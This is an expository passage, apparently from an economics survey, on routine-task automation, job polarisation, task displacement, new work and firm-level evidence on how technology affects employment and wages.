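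## Routine tasks and the decline of middle-wage jobs

The idea that computers replace routine work comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They accepted that firms with more computers employ more graduates, but thought that "skill-biased" labels this pattern without explaining it. They argued that a computer can do a task if someone can write down the rules completely enough for a machine to follow, and they called such tasks routine.

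A task is routine in this sense if people can state all the rules for doing it, even if it is hard. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is routine, although few people can do it in their heads. Nobody could state all the rules a driver follows in city traffic, so driving there is not routine, even though most adults manage it. The paper sorts tasks into four groups and predicts a different effect of computers on each.

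| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, bank tellers' work: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

Machines had been taking over repetitive manual work since the Industrial Revolution, but the automation of office work was new. Nineteenth-century technology had greatly increased the demand for clerks to handle information, whereas computers could do much of the clerks' work.

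The formal model has two kinds of task. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is the amount of routine work that computers do, L_N is nonroutine labour and β is the weight on nonroutine tasks. Since a firm can swap routine workers for computers, it will pay them no more than the computers would cost. If β is one half and computing becomes half as expensive, the pay for a given amount of routine work also halves. Firms then use four times as much routine input for each unit of nonroutine labour, with computers supplying all of the increase, and the pay for nonroutine work doubles. Some routine workers therefore switch to nonroutine work.

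The only nonroutine tasks in the model are analytic and interactive, so it leaves out cleaners and drivers. It therefore predicts fewer clerks and assemblers and more managers and professionals, but makes no prediction about the lowest-paid jobs.

### Measuring tasks from job descriptions

To test the theory, Autor and colleagues needed data on what people did at work, which wage surveys don't include. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government handbook for matching job seekers to vacancies. Government examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 features. The researchers chose five of the ratings to represent different kinds of task and combined them with employment data for 1960 to 1998. They converted each rating into a percentile of its 1960 distribution, so the 1960 average for every kind of task is 50.

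| Kind of task | Rating used | Change, 1960–70 | Change, 1970–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +2.5 | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +1.1 | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits or standards | +2.2 | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | +4.0 | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | Eye, hand and foot coordination | −3.1 | −4.9 |

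These changes reflect people moving between occupations, since the ratings are fixed at their 1977 values. Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s. Routine cognitive work then barely changed in the 1970s and fell quickly after 1980, while routine manual work started to fall only in the 1980s. The timing is consistent with an explanation based on computers. But in these data, nonroutine manual work, which the theory places at the bottom of the wage scale, shrank in every decade.

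The ratings are rough measures of the tasks workers do. The finger dexterity rating, for example, picks out people who attach hands to watches, but surgeons need dexterity too. When the researchers replaced each rating with a blend of several similar ones, the general pattern held, with two exceptions. The link between computers and routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s, and the link with nonroutine interactive work already appeared in the 1960s, too early for computers to have caused it. Alexandra Spitz used German surveys covering 1979 to 1999, which recorded tasks much more precisely, and found that computers replaced repetitive work and complemented analytical and interactive work. Her findings make it less likely that the American result is a product of imprecise ratings.

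### Industries and occupations

Industries with more routine work adopted more computers, as we would expect if computers replace such work. An industry whose share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. In the 1990s, for each additional 10 percentage points of growth in computer use per decade, an industry cut routine cognitive work by a further 1.8 points and routine manual work by 2.5, and raised nonroutine analytic work by 1.2. The same regression shows no significant link in the 1960s, so these industries were not just continuing an older trend. Still, computer use accounted for only 4 to 12 percent of the differences between industries in how their tasks changed in the 1990s.

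Hiring more graduates does not explain the whole shift. Workers who had only finished high school also moved out of routine jobs faster in rapidly computerising industries. The tasks within occupations changed too. A 1976 government guide describes secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, while the 2000 edition describes many of them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Examiners re-rated many occupations between 1977 and 1991, and routine cognitive work fell most in those where computer use grew fastest. Routine manual work showed no such relationship.

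Autor and colleagues' main estimate is that computers explain 60 percent of the growth in demand for graduates, although the 2001 draft of *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* put it at 30 to 40 percent. The final version also contains a wide range of estimates. Computers explain 20 to 25 percent of the growth from 1970 to 1998 if only movements between occupations count, but 60 to 90 percent if changes within occupations count too and the period starts in 1980.

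One reason to doubt the higher range is that it implies computers raised graduates' share of employment by 3.7 percentage points a decade, while by the same method, all the observed task changes together would have raised it by only 2.4 points. Either something else was pushing work back towards routine tasks, or the estimate attributes too much to computers.

### Why the middle shrinks

Many routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and machine operation, pay mid-range wages. Managers and professionals earn more, while cleaners and kitchen staff earn less and do manual work that computers could not take over. A bookkeeper without a degree who is replaced by software may not be able to become a lawyer but can usually take a job in a kitchen. Employment should therefore shrink in middle-wage jobs and grow in high-wage and low-wage ones, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

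The effect on pay at the bottom is less clear. Displaced clerks push pay down by competing with people already in low-wage jobs, but well-paid professionals may push it up by eating out more and hiring more cleaners. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

European employment figures fit the prediction that middle-wage jobs would decline well. Autor reproduces calculations by Goos, Manning and Salomons showing that middle-wage occupations lost employment share in all sixteen countries studied between 1993 and 2010. The loss was 4.9 percentage points in Portugal, 6.7 in Germany, 10.9 in the United Kingdom and 14.9 in Ireland. These countries have very different unions and minimum wages, so the cause is probably something they had in common. Candidates include technology and trade with countries where factory wages are lower.

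Middle-wage employment has also shrunk in the United States, but growth in low-wage and high-wage jobs varies by decade and data source. *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality* (Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz, 2013) compares the changes in employment with changes in pay.

| Decade | Occupations with the fastest job growth | Pay at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | High-wage ones in census data, but both high- and low-wage ones in the monthly household survey | Fell behind the middle until about 1987 |
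| 1990s | High- and low-wage ones | Gained on the middle |
| 2000s | Low-wage ones only | Fell |

### Do changes in jobs explain changes in pay?

Mishel and colleagues deny that polarisation explains wage inequality, though they take no position on whether it happened. They point out that middle-wage occupations have been shrinking since at least 1950, but inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. The decline has also been smooth, while the gap between middle and low earners widened sharply from about 1979 and then started to narrow in 1986 or 1987. It is hard to see how a steady trend could have caused such an abrupt reversal.

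They also test each step by which changes in employment are supposed to affect pay. If demand for an occupation rises, its share of jobs and its wage should both grow, and the change in its wage should then affect overall inequality. Decade by decade, they find little or no connection between changes in an occupation's employment and changes in its wage, or between occupational wages and overall wages.

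Autor and David Dorn argued that rising demand for low-wage services, such as restaurant work and cleaning, pushed up both employment and pay in these jobs between 1980 and 2005. But nearly all of the wage growth came in the late 1990s, when the jobs' share of employment was flat, and most of the employment growth came in the 2000s, when their wages were falling. Excluding police and similar jobs, these occupations made up less than 13 percent of employment in 2007, only 2.1 percentage points more than in 1979.

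The routine-task theory can explain why low-wage jobs might grow while their pay falls, since displaced clerks who take kitchen jobs would add to the supply of workers there. This reasonably defends the theory's account of jobs but weakens it as an explanation of wages. If polarisation can either raise or lower pay at the bottom, it can't by itself explain why that pay rose in the 1990s and fell in the decades before and after.

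Mishel and colleagues also found that a large and growing share of the rise in inequality occurred among people in the same detailed occupation. This doesn't rule out computers as a cause, because they can change the work within an occupation. If some secretaries start managing projects while others continue to type, their pay may diverge even though the census counts them all as secretaries. The re-rated job descriptions show that tasks did change within occupations, but they give each occupation only one score, so they can't show whether the change made pay within it more unequal.

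Measured polarisation also depends on how statisticians classify occupations. If a company gives the better-paid half of its secretaries the title of office manager, the statistics will show a middle-wage occupation shrinking and a high-wage one growing, even if nobody's work or pay has changed. Results can also differ between surveys. In Autor, Levy and Murnane's data, the average score for nonroutine interactive work in 1980 is 55.4 in the census and 53.3 in the household survey. This 2.1-point gap is too small to explain the 11.5-point rise after 1970, but it is nearly half of the change over the 1970s. Evidence of a long-run decline in routine work is therefore more reliable than claims about which decade was polarised.

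### Task displacement and real wages

Economists can test the theory without tracking the growth and decline of occupations. Acemoglu and Restrepo do so in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), which Autor summarises in *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)* (2026). They divide American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. They then estimate the share of each group's tasks lost to machines and compare it with the change in the group's real wage from 1980 to 2016.

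For each industry, they multiply three numbers:

1. the share of the group's total pay that it earned in that industry in 1980;
2. the share of the group's pay there that came from routine jobs, divided by the same share for all the industry's workers;
3. the percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation.

The group's task displacement is the sum of these results across industries. Suppose a group of men without degrees earned 40 percent of its pay in car manufacturing and the rest in industries with no automation. Routine jobs provided 75 percent of the group's pay in car manufacturing, compared with 50 percent for all car workers, a ratio of 1.5. If automation cut the industry's labour share by 30 percent, the group's displacement would be 0.4 × 1.5 × 30, or 18 percent. A group of graduates that also earned 40 percent of its pay in car manufacturing, but only 25 percent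 of that from routine jobs, would have a displacement of 6 percent.

The third number is the hardest to measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it from the spread of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery across 49 industries between 1987 and 2016. Together these explain 45 percent of the differences between industries in how their labour shares changed, while moving work abroad explains 2 percent. The relationship between automation and the labour share is unchanged after accounting for imports, union membership, profit margins and the dominance of large firms. These checks matter because a labour share can also fall when firms gain market power.

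Some groups of workers lost about a quarter of their tasks, while others lost none. Losses were largest in the middle of the wage scale and among workers without degrees. When Acemoglu and Restrepo plot wage growth against displacement, the slope is −1.65 with a standard error of 0.10. At that slope, if one group's displacement is 12 percentage points higher than another's, its wages would end up about 18 percent lower relative to the other group's than in 1980. Real wages fell by 12 percent in the fifth of groups with the most displacement and rose by about 26 percent in the least exposed groups. The main regressions also adjust for education, sex and how well each group's industries did, which helps to separate the effect of displacement from a general rise in the reward for schooling. Even among groups with the same education, more displacement is associated with lower wage growth.

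From 1950 to 1980, real wages grew by roughly 50 percent even for the groups that later lost the most tasks. The slope for those years is −0.28 with a standard error just as large, so it could easily be zero. This partly answers Mishel and colleagues' point about timing. Middle-wage jobs were already shrinking in those decades, but the workers who later fell behind had not yet begun to, so the decline of such jobs is a poor measure of automation. The study does not answer the point about individual decades, because it treats 1980 to 2016 as one long change and cannot explain why low earners stopped losing ground around 1987.

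### Why real wages can fall

The real wages of American workers without degrees fell after 1980, even though these workers became scarcer relative to graduates. The two-skill model does not easily explain this, because their scarcity should have raised their pay. Technology that helped graduates should have raised it too, as in other models without displacement.

In the simplest form of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, when the technology does not change how well people do the tasks they keep, the change in a group's wage is

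change in wage = (1 / λ) × (growth in output − share of tasks lost)

where λ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If output grows by 5 percent and the group loses 18 percent of its tasks, its wage falls whatever the value of λ. With λ equal to one, it falls by about 12 percent.

This formula leaves out competition between groups. Men who lose factory jobs apply for work that women used to do, which spreads some of the loss to women. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects. Displacement alone would have narrowed the gender pay gap by 6 percent, but with ripple effects the figure is only 2 percent. When they include these effects, they find that task displacement raised the college premium by 21 percent, or about 80 percent of the actual increase, and the postgraduate premium by 22 percent, or 55 percent of the actual increase.

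These large shares depend on the assumptions that machines take over only routine tasks and that every group within an industry loses its routine tasks at the same rate. The model also does not account for much of the wage growth among the highest-paid professionals, so something else must have contributed to it.

The displacement brought little productivity growth. Machines took over tasks worth about 10 percent of GDP and did them about 30 percent more cheaply, which raised total factor productivity by only about 3 percent over 36 years, while actual productivity grew by 35 percent. Automation of this kind could therefore affect wages greatly while contributing little to growth, as in the earlier example where the cost saving was too small to make up for the lost tasks. Most productivity growth must have come from other improvements, whose effects on different groups of workers this study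 does not measure.

### Learning from examples

The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks draws on a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." An experienced driver knows when it is safe to pull out, but could not write instructions good enough for a machine. This kind of knowledge is called tacit, while knowledge that people can set down in words or rules, such as how to calculate the interest on a loan, is called codified. As long as programmers had to write every rule, software could use only codified knowledge, and workers with tacit skills were fairly safe from automation.

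With machine learning, engineers do not have to write rules for a task, such as how to recognise a handwritten seven. To build software that reads handwritten cheques, they collect images of cheques together with the correct amounts, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match. People learn many tacit skills in much the same way, by seeing examples and correcting mistakes.

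Autor, Levy and Murnane knew about this approach and wrote only that nonroutine tasks did not *yet* lend themselves to computers. In a footnote, they described neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, as still under development and of little importance to the computer revolution up to then. The speech recognition of the time could handle words and short phrases, but only rudimentary conversation. Deciphering the handwriting on a cheque was one of their two main examples of a nonroutine task, yet Cabot Bank's software was already reading the amounts on cheques in the 1990s. The other example was driving in traffic, and driverless trucks now run on some routes. Language models also draft legal documents and suggest diagnoses. In 2003, the three researchers expected computers to support these two kinds of work rather than take them over.

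Software that learns is limited instead by its need for plenty of good examples or some way to check whether a result is right. Drafting a standard contract meets the first condition, even though no one could write down all the rules of good drafting. Tracing a leak in an old house may meet neither, since plumbers rarely record what they saw and tried. Language models learn largely from text, so they readily acquire written knowledge, including much of what new graduates learned in their courses. That is one proposed reason why young workers in occupations exposed to AI have done worse since 2022.

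The routine-task theory can still be right about the decades it was designed to explain. But its list of routine occupations is a poor guide to AI, because many of the jobs AI can now affect are professional ones that count as safe under that list. To apply Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to AI, researchers would need a new list of the tasks machines can take over.

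## Industries and occupations over the long run

Over several decades, total demand for labour can rise even as many tasks disappear, because people take up new kinds of work and customers move their spending between industries. A list of automated tasks covers only the lost work. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure all of these changes together for the United States between 1947 and 2017.

### Splitting up the national wage bill

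Acemoglu and Restrepo take the private-sector wage bill per head of population and divide its growth into four parts:

1. The productivity effect is growth in GDP per person, which would raise the wage bill in proportion if nothing else changed.
2. The composition effect comes from spending that moves between industries with high and low labour shares.
3. The substitution effect is the change in labour shares that wages and machine costs would cause if people and machines kept their existing tasks.
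4. The change in task content is whatever remains.

The first two parts come from national accounts. The third also needs assumptions, chiefly an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 between labour and capital. Suppose labour's share of value added in one industry falls by 5 percent, from 60 to 57 percent, while wages rise by 5 percent relative to machine costs, after allowing for productivity. At an elasticity of 0.8, the wage rise alone would have raised the labour share by about 0.4 percent, so the change in task content is −5.4 percent.

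When this remainder is negative over a five-year window, Acemoglu and Restrepo count it as displacement. When it is positive, they count it as reinstatement. Adding up the industries gives these annual rates:

| | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

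The composition and substitution effects were small in both periods. Before 1987, automation displaced a lot of labour, but new tasks made up for it. After 1987, new tasks no longer fully offset displacement, and the shortfall reduced labour demand by about 10 percent over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement was about 1.1 percent a year.

Most of the slowdown in wage bill growth comes from slower productivity growth, which accounts for 0.86 of the 1.17 percentage point decline. The change in task content accounts for 0.34 points. The two are not fully separate, since new tasks also raise productivity, but increased automation is not the main contributor in this breakdown.

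Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farmers bought horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, labour's share of value added in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Total labour demand still rose because production shifted towards industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. After 1987, workers and spending moved from manufacturing to services, but this shift gave labour demand no comparable boost because the two sectors had similar labour shares.

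### How far to trust a remainder

This calculation does not directly measure machines taking over tasks. If firms raise their profit margins, or gain enough power over their workers to pay them less, the labour share falls and the calculation counts the fall as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge both problems. Moving tasks abroad has the same effect, and they find that it lowered measured task content in some industries, though mostly not the ones that automated.

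The separate estimates of displacement and reinstatement are less reliable than the difference between them. If automation cuts an industry's task content by 6 percent while new tasks raise it by 4 percent, the method yields 2 percent displacement and no reinstatement. Errors in the data can instead inflate both totals. If statisticians overestimate the labour share in some industries and underestimate it in others, both totals rise by similar amounts. Using five-year averages reduces this problem but does not remove it.

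Some independent evidence supports the estimates of task content. Task content fell more in industries with more robots or more routine jobs, and rose in industries with more employment in occupations that were gaining new job titles. In the later study that Autor summarises, direct measures of automation are also associated with falling labour shares. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that, without any change in task content, explaining the labour shares would take productivity gains several times larger than those that occurred. But the direct measures all cover the years since 1987, so the claim that new tasks balanced automation in earlier decades is based only on the remainder.

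### Counting new job titles

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) identifies new work directly from census job titles. Americans describe their jobs on census forms in their own words, and clerks look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 titles. When clerks keep meeting a title that fits nothing in the index, managers add it if they judge it distinct and common enough. They added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. *New Frontiers* compares successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and excludes rewordings. For example, "software applications developer" did not count as new because "software developer" was already listed.

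The index adds a title when a specialism becomes common, which may be long after it began. Restaurants, for example, had wine waiters well before the index added a title for them in 2010. Many new titles also divide up existing work, such as "solar photovoltaic electrician", added in 2018.

The researchers estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. These figures are rough because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, the researchers count 60 percent of its workers as holding new titles.

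Individual census forms from 1940, now public, allow a partial check. Occupations with a larger share of new titles had more workers, but the increase was less than proportional, so the method may overstate new work. However, the Census Bureau rarely deletes obsolete titles, and assigning workers to jobs that no longer exist would understate new work. It is plausible that a majority of today's workers do new kinds of work. But 60 percent of them would not necessarily be jobless without it, since most of the electricians who fit solar panels could presumably wire houses instead.

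The kind of worker who gets new work has changed. Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles were spread across the wage scale roughly as existing jobs were, with plenty in factories and offices. After 1980, they became much rarer in these middle-paid occupations. New professional work fully offset this decline for college graduates, but for workers without degrees the replacement was mostly low-paid work in personal and health services. New work can therefore sustain total demand for labour while leaving a displaced clerk with worse options.

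New work may pay better than old work in the same occupation. In 1940, people with new job titles earned 6 percent more than similar people in the same broad occupation, though this may be because employers gave the new jobs to more capable workers.

### Two kinds of patent

Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with job descriptions to find out where new work comes from. They classed a patent as automating an occupation if the patent resembled the tasks that workers in the occupation did. For example, an automatic mail-processing machine patented in 1976 matches the work of mail handlers. They classed a patent as augmenting an occupation if the patent resembled what the occupation produces, which they took from the job titles. For example, a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails matches the occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent can automate one occupation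 and augment another, and occupations with many patents of one kind usually have many of the other.

The two kinds of patent were nevertheless associated with different outcomes. Occupations with 10 percent more augmenting patents gained new titles about 2 percent faster over a decade. Automating patents had no clear effect on new titles after controlling for augmenting ones. Employment grew by an extra 0.14 percent a decade in occupations with 10 percent more augmenting patents, and by 0.10 percent less in those with 10 percent more automating patents.

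Inventors may turn to occupations that are already growing, so the researchers also estimated the effects using only the variation in patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. These estimates were larger, at +0.36 and −0.42 percent. The employment results test the classification more independently than the counts of new job titles do, because the index of job titles supplies both those counts and the text that defines an augmenting patent.

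Trade and demographic change, as well as technology, affected the creation of new work. Import competition from China slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit, although those occupations had shown no such weakness in the previous two decades. New titles appeared faster where the changing age of the population raised demand, particularly in jobs such as cleaning, nursing and waiting at tables.

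These comparisons are between occupations. If automation shrinks one occupation and its workers move to another, the estimates show a loss in the first relative to the second, even though total employment may not change. The estimates support Acemoglu and Restrepo's distinction between displacement and reinstatement, but they do not measure the net effect of the two on national employment.

The estimates also give some support to the claim that the balance worsened. In the simpler estimates, augmenting patents raised employment less after 1980 than before, and automating patents reduced it more. The estimates based on earlier breakthroughs moved in the same directions, but those for 1940 to 1980 are too imprecise to establish a change.

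### Cloth, steel and cars

National employment figures combine industries that are adding workers with industries that are losing them. According to Bessen, production jobs in American mills that wove broad cloth fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and those in primary steelmaking fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Before these declines, both industries had added workers for a much longer period, even as output per worker rose fast.

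Bessen attributes the reversal to customers who came to have nearly all they wanted. His rough estimates of the elasticity of demand fall a long way:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more labour even though each yard took far less.

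Two older explanations account for the decline but not for the growth before it. One is that workers leave the industries where productivity grows fastest, because those industries need fewer of them. But in the nineteenth century, output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year in cotton and steel and about 2.4 percent in grain farming, yet farming's share of jobs fell. The other is that people spend a smaller part of their income on necessities as they grow richer. That fits the twentieth century but does not explain why Americans bought so much more cloth in the nineteenth. Growth also began soon after particular inventions. The power loom reached American mills in 1814, the Bessemer process reached the country's steelmakers in 1856, and Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913.

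Bessen's demand curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person. He fitted each curve to the same long, smooth series that he then compared it with, which makes the close fit less impressive. Employment fell below his predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, when imports took a growing share of sales. In his account, satisfied demand explains most of the long decline in employment, but not all of the final job losses.

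His model also leaves out new products and close substitutes, either of which could start or end a boom. It doesn't show when demand for, say, legal advice will become inelastic, and the timing differs between industries. The turning point came nearly a century later in cars than in textiles.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

People who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite bank tellers. Cash machines spread through American banking from the 1970s and took over the task of counting out cash. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) writes that better information systems allowed more bank staff to offer customers credit cards, loans, mortgages and investments instead. The usual account adds that branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. If a branch that once needed ten tellers can manage with six, a bank that opens two-thirds more branches still needs as many tellers as before.

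The case looks less reassuring for bank tellers over a longer period. Autor and colleagues list tellers among the clerical occupations that gained few new job titles between 1980 and 2018 and whose share of employment fell considerably. An occupation's share can fall even while its numbers grow. If the number of tellers rises by 10 percent while total employment rises by 50 percent, their share of jobs falls by more than a quarter. During the 2010s, however, the number of tellers also fell, as customers moved to online banking and banks closed branches.

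The later fall in teller employment is consistent with the earlier account of cash machines. Cash machines removed one task and left the branch in place, whereas online banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch. A study that stopped in the 1990s would still have reached too optimistic a conclusion about tellers, though perhaps not about cash machines.

### Telephone operators

Until about 1920, an operator connected nearly every American telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, employed so many young women in this work that it was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940, it replaced local operators with mechanical switches and dial telephones in over half of its network, one city or exchange at a time.

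Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, use the staggered timing of the change to dial telephone service across 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed, each typically all at once. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after the change. Operators made up only about 2 percent of employment in this group, but turnover was high. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the young women in the most affected generations.

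The existing operators are hard to trace because many women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women in successive censuses. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial service with operators elsewhere and with similar women in other jobs. Ten years later, the operators whose exchanges had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, while others, especially older women, had stopped working. Many women of that generation stopped working anyway as they grew older, which limits the average loss, but those who had wanted to stay lost one of the few careers open to them.

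Young women who entered the labour market later did better. Their employment rate did not fall in the cities that lost operators' jobs. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and some took lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that wages had to fall for these women to find work, although wage data from the period are limited.

Dial switching raised productivity very little, so the new jobs did not come from savings on telephone calls. In the task model, this kind of technology is the most likely to reduce labour demand. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers instead found new uses for young women who would otherwise have become operators. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand,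 so it depended on whether other employers could expand.

Telephone operators' jobs also lasted much longer than the single task of connecting calls would suggest. According to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, AT&T took nearly a century to automate this task because almost everything else the company did had developed around its operators. Even then, the switches paid for themselves only in larger markets.

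### Cheque processing at Cabot Bank

Unlike the other cases, the two departments at Cabot Bank adopted the same technology in the same year, 1994. In their Boston Fed article, Autor, Levy and Murnane could therefore compare what two sets of managers did with it.

In the deposit department at Cabot, a bank, software read the amounts on about 57 percent of cheques by 1999, and people keyed in the rest from images. The department needed 53 workers per million cheques, down from 67. But daily volume had grown from 1 million cheques in 1988 to 2.8 million a decade later. That volume required about 148 workers at the new rate, compared with about 188 at the old one, but this was still more than twice the 67 needed for 1 million cheques at the old rate. Most of the extra cheques, however, came from Cabot's purchases of other banks.

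Upstairs, 650 people had dealt with 65,000 problem cheques a day. One clerk handled stopped payments, another overdrafts and another doubtful signatures, so three clerks might each search for the same cheque. Managers asked the staff what to change, then gave each clerk responsibility for whole customer accounts. They began this reorganisation before the imaging system was running, and staff numbers fell to 530. A year after imaging was introduced, there were 470 staff. Had the two changes happened together, an observer would probably have attributed all 180 lost jobs to the software. The changes were still partly connected, because managers had designed the reorganisation with imaging in mind.

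Cabot dismissed nobody upstairs, because about 30 percent of staff left each year anyway. Almost all the jobs that disappeared had belonged to people who had not gone beyond high school. As with the telephone exchanges, the employer's records do not include the people who might later have taken those jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross could look for such people in the census when they studied the exchanges, but nobody followed the young people Cabot did not hire.

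### Why cases cannot give frequencies

A single good case can refute a general claim. The telephone exchanges show that eliminating a common job need not lower employment among the next generation, and that a recovery in total employment does not necessarily protect the people who lost their jobs. Cabot Bank shows that a technology need not determine how employers divide up the remaining work. The textile mills show that productivity growth in one industry can add jobs for a century and then remove them.

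These cases do not show how often each outcome occurs, because researchers choose cases that are interesting and well documented. Telephone operation was a large occupation, the change was sudden, and newspapers reported its date in each city. Gradual losses, such as an office employing one fewer typist each year, are less likely to be studied. Bessen's three industries all became enormous before they shrank, so his sample excludes any industry in which machinery cut employment from the start. He notes that other researchers find the same rise and fall across manufacturing generally, but that is little evidence about offices.

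A better way to estimate frequencies is to follow every entry on a complete list. Bessen did this with the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found that by 2010 automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Others disappeared because people stopped living in boarding houses or because the telegraph became obsolete. This count includes only occupations that vanished, so it would miss losses like those in the weaving mills, where about 95 percent of production jobs disappeared.

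## Firms and regions that adopted software and machines

A mill or a telephone exchange with a well-documented history may not be typical. Economists can use tax and payroll records to follow thousands of ordinary firms. But firms choose when to buy technology, and they often buy it when business is good, so adopters might have grown anyway. The best studies therefore look for firms that got a technology earlier or more cheaply than similar firms for reasons unrelated to their performance.

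### Graduates and other workers

In the late 1990s Norway's government set out to bring broadband to the whole country at a uniform price. Funds were limited and the terrain was difficult, so some municipalities got it years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses these delays to compare wages and employment in 428 municipalities between 2001 and 2007.

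Going from no broadband coverage to full coverage raised college graduates' hourly wages by about 2 percent and their employment rate by about 2 percentage points. It lowered the wages of people without a high school diploma by about 1.1 percent and had no clear effect on their employment rate. For people who had finished high school but not college, neither effect was clearly different from zero. Broadband thus added about 3 log points to a wage gap of about 27 log points between college graduates and the least educated.

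These are averages over all workers in a municipality, including those whose employers never got broadband. A 10 percentage point rise in coverage led only about 2.3 percent more firms to adopt broadband, so the effect within adopting firms was probably larger.

The comparison would be misleading if broadband had gone first to places where graduates' pay was already rising faster. Akerman and colleagues find no link between when broadband arrived and earlier growth in wages or employment. Until 2002, the more urban municipalities did get broadband sooner, but the results hardly change when the researchers leave out the three biggest cities or allow each municipality its own trend.

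Company accounts show a similar pattern. A firm that spent 1 percent more on graduates produced about 0.13 percent more value added without broadband, and 0.20 percent more with full coverage in its municipality. For workers without a high school diploma, the figure fell from 0.30 to 0.27 percent. Only about a fifth of the rise in graduates' marginal product reached their pay in the short run, so wages alone understate how much more useful graduates became to their employers.

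Akerman and colleagues' study of broadband provides some of the best evidence for skill-biased technological change, because it concerns a specific technology whose arrival firms did not control. They also find suggestive evidence, consistent with the routine-task theory, that broadband raised pay for nonroutine analytical work and lowered it for routine work, which less educated workers do more often.

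New factory machinery had a different effect in Finland. In *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025) study an EU programme that helps small and medium-sized manufacturers buy equipment such as robots and computer-controlled cutting machines. A typical grant was €80,000 and covered 15 to 35 percent of the cost. They compare firms that won a grant with applicants that did not, adjusting for each applicant's chance of success, which they estimate from officials' written evaluations. The main sample in their slides on the study, *What Do Technology Grants Do?* (2025), has 2,031 firms with an average of 18 employees.

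Winning a grant raised employment by about 23 percent over the next five years, with an uncertainty range of about 9 to 38 percent. It did not change workers' average schooling, and the estimate rules out an increase of more than 0.15 years. Schooling rose by 0.4 years over the same period in both winning and losing firms, so something other than the subsidised machines was raising it. Winning a grant also raised revenue by about 30 percent, while revenue per worker and labour's share of revenue stayed about the same.

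In their applications, 74 percent of these firms mentioned expansion and only 14 percent mentioned reasons to do with their workforce. One maker of engine pistons bought a robot arm and a computer-controlled cutting machine to produce larger, lighter pistons. "With the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons," its chief executive told the researchers. The robot arm automated some tasks, but the firm grew because it had a better product to sell. Hirvonen and colleagues found that demand for skills increased even among the few applicants that particularly wanted to automate.

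The grant money itself might also help a firm grow, whatever the firm buys. This explanation is less likely because the researchers found similar results for large equipment purchases made without subsidies, although firms may time such purchases to coincide with growth. The researchers caution in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), an earlier version of the study, that the results do not directly apply to the internet or to new office technology. The Norwegian finding that broadband favoured graduates is therefore compatible with the Finnish finding that small manufacturers needed much the same kinds of worker as before when they used machines to make new products.

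### Workers already at the firm

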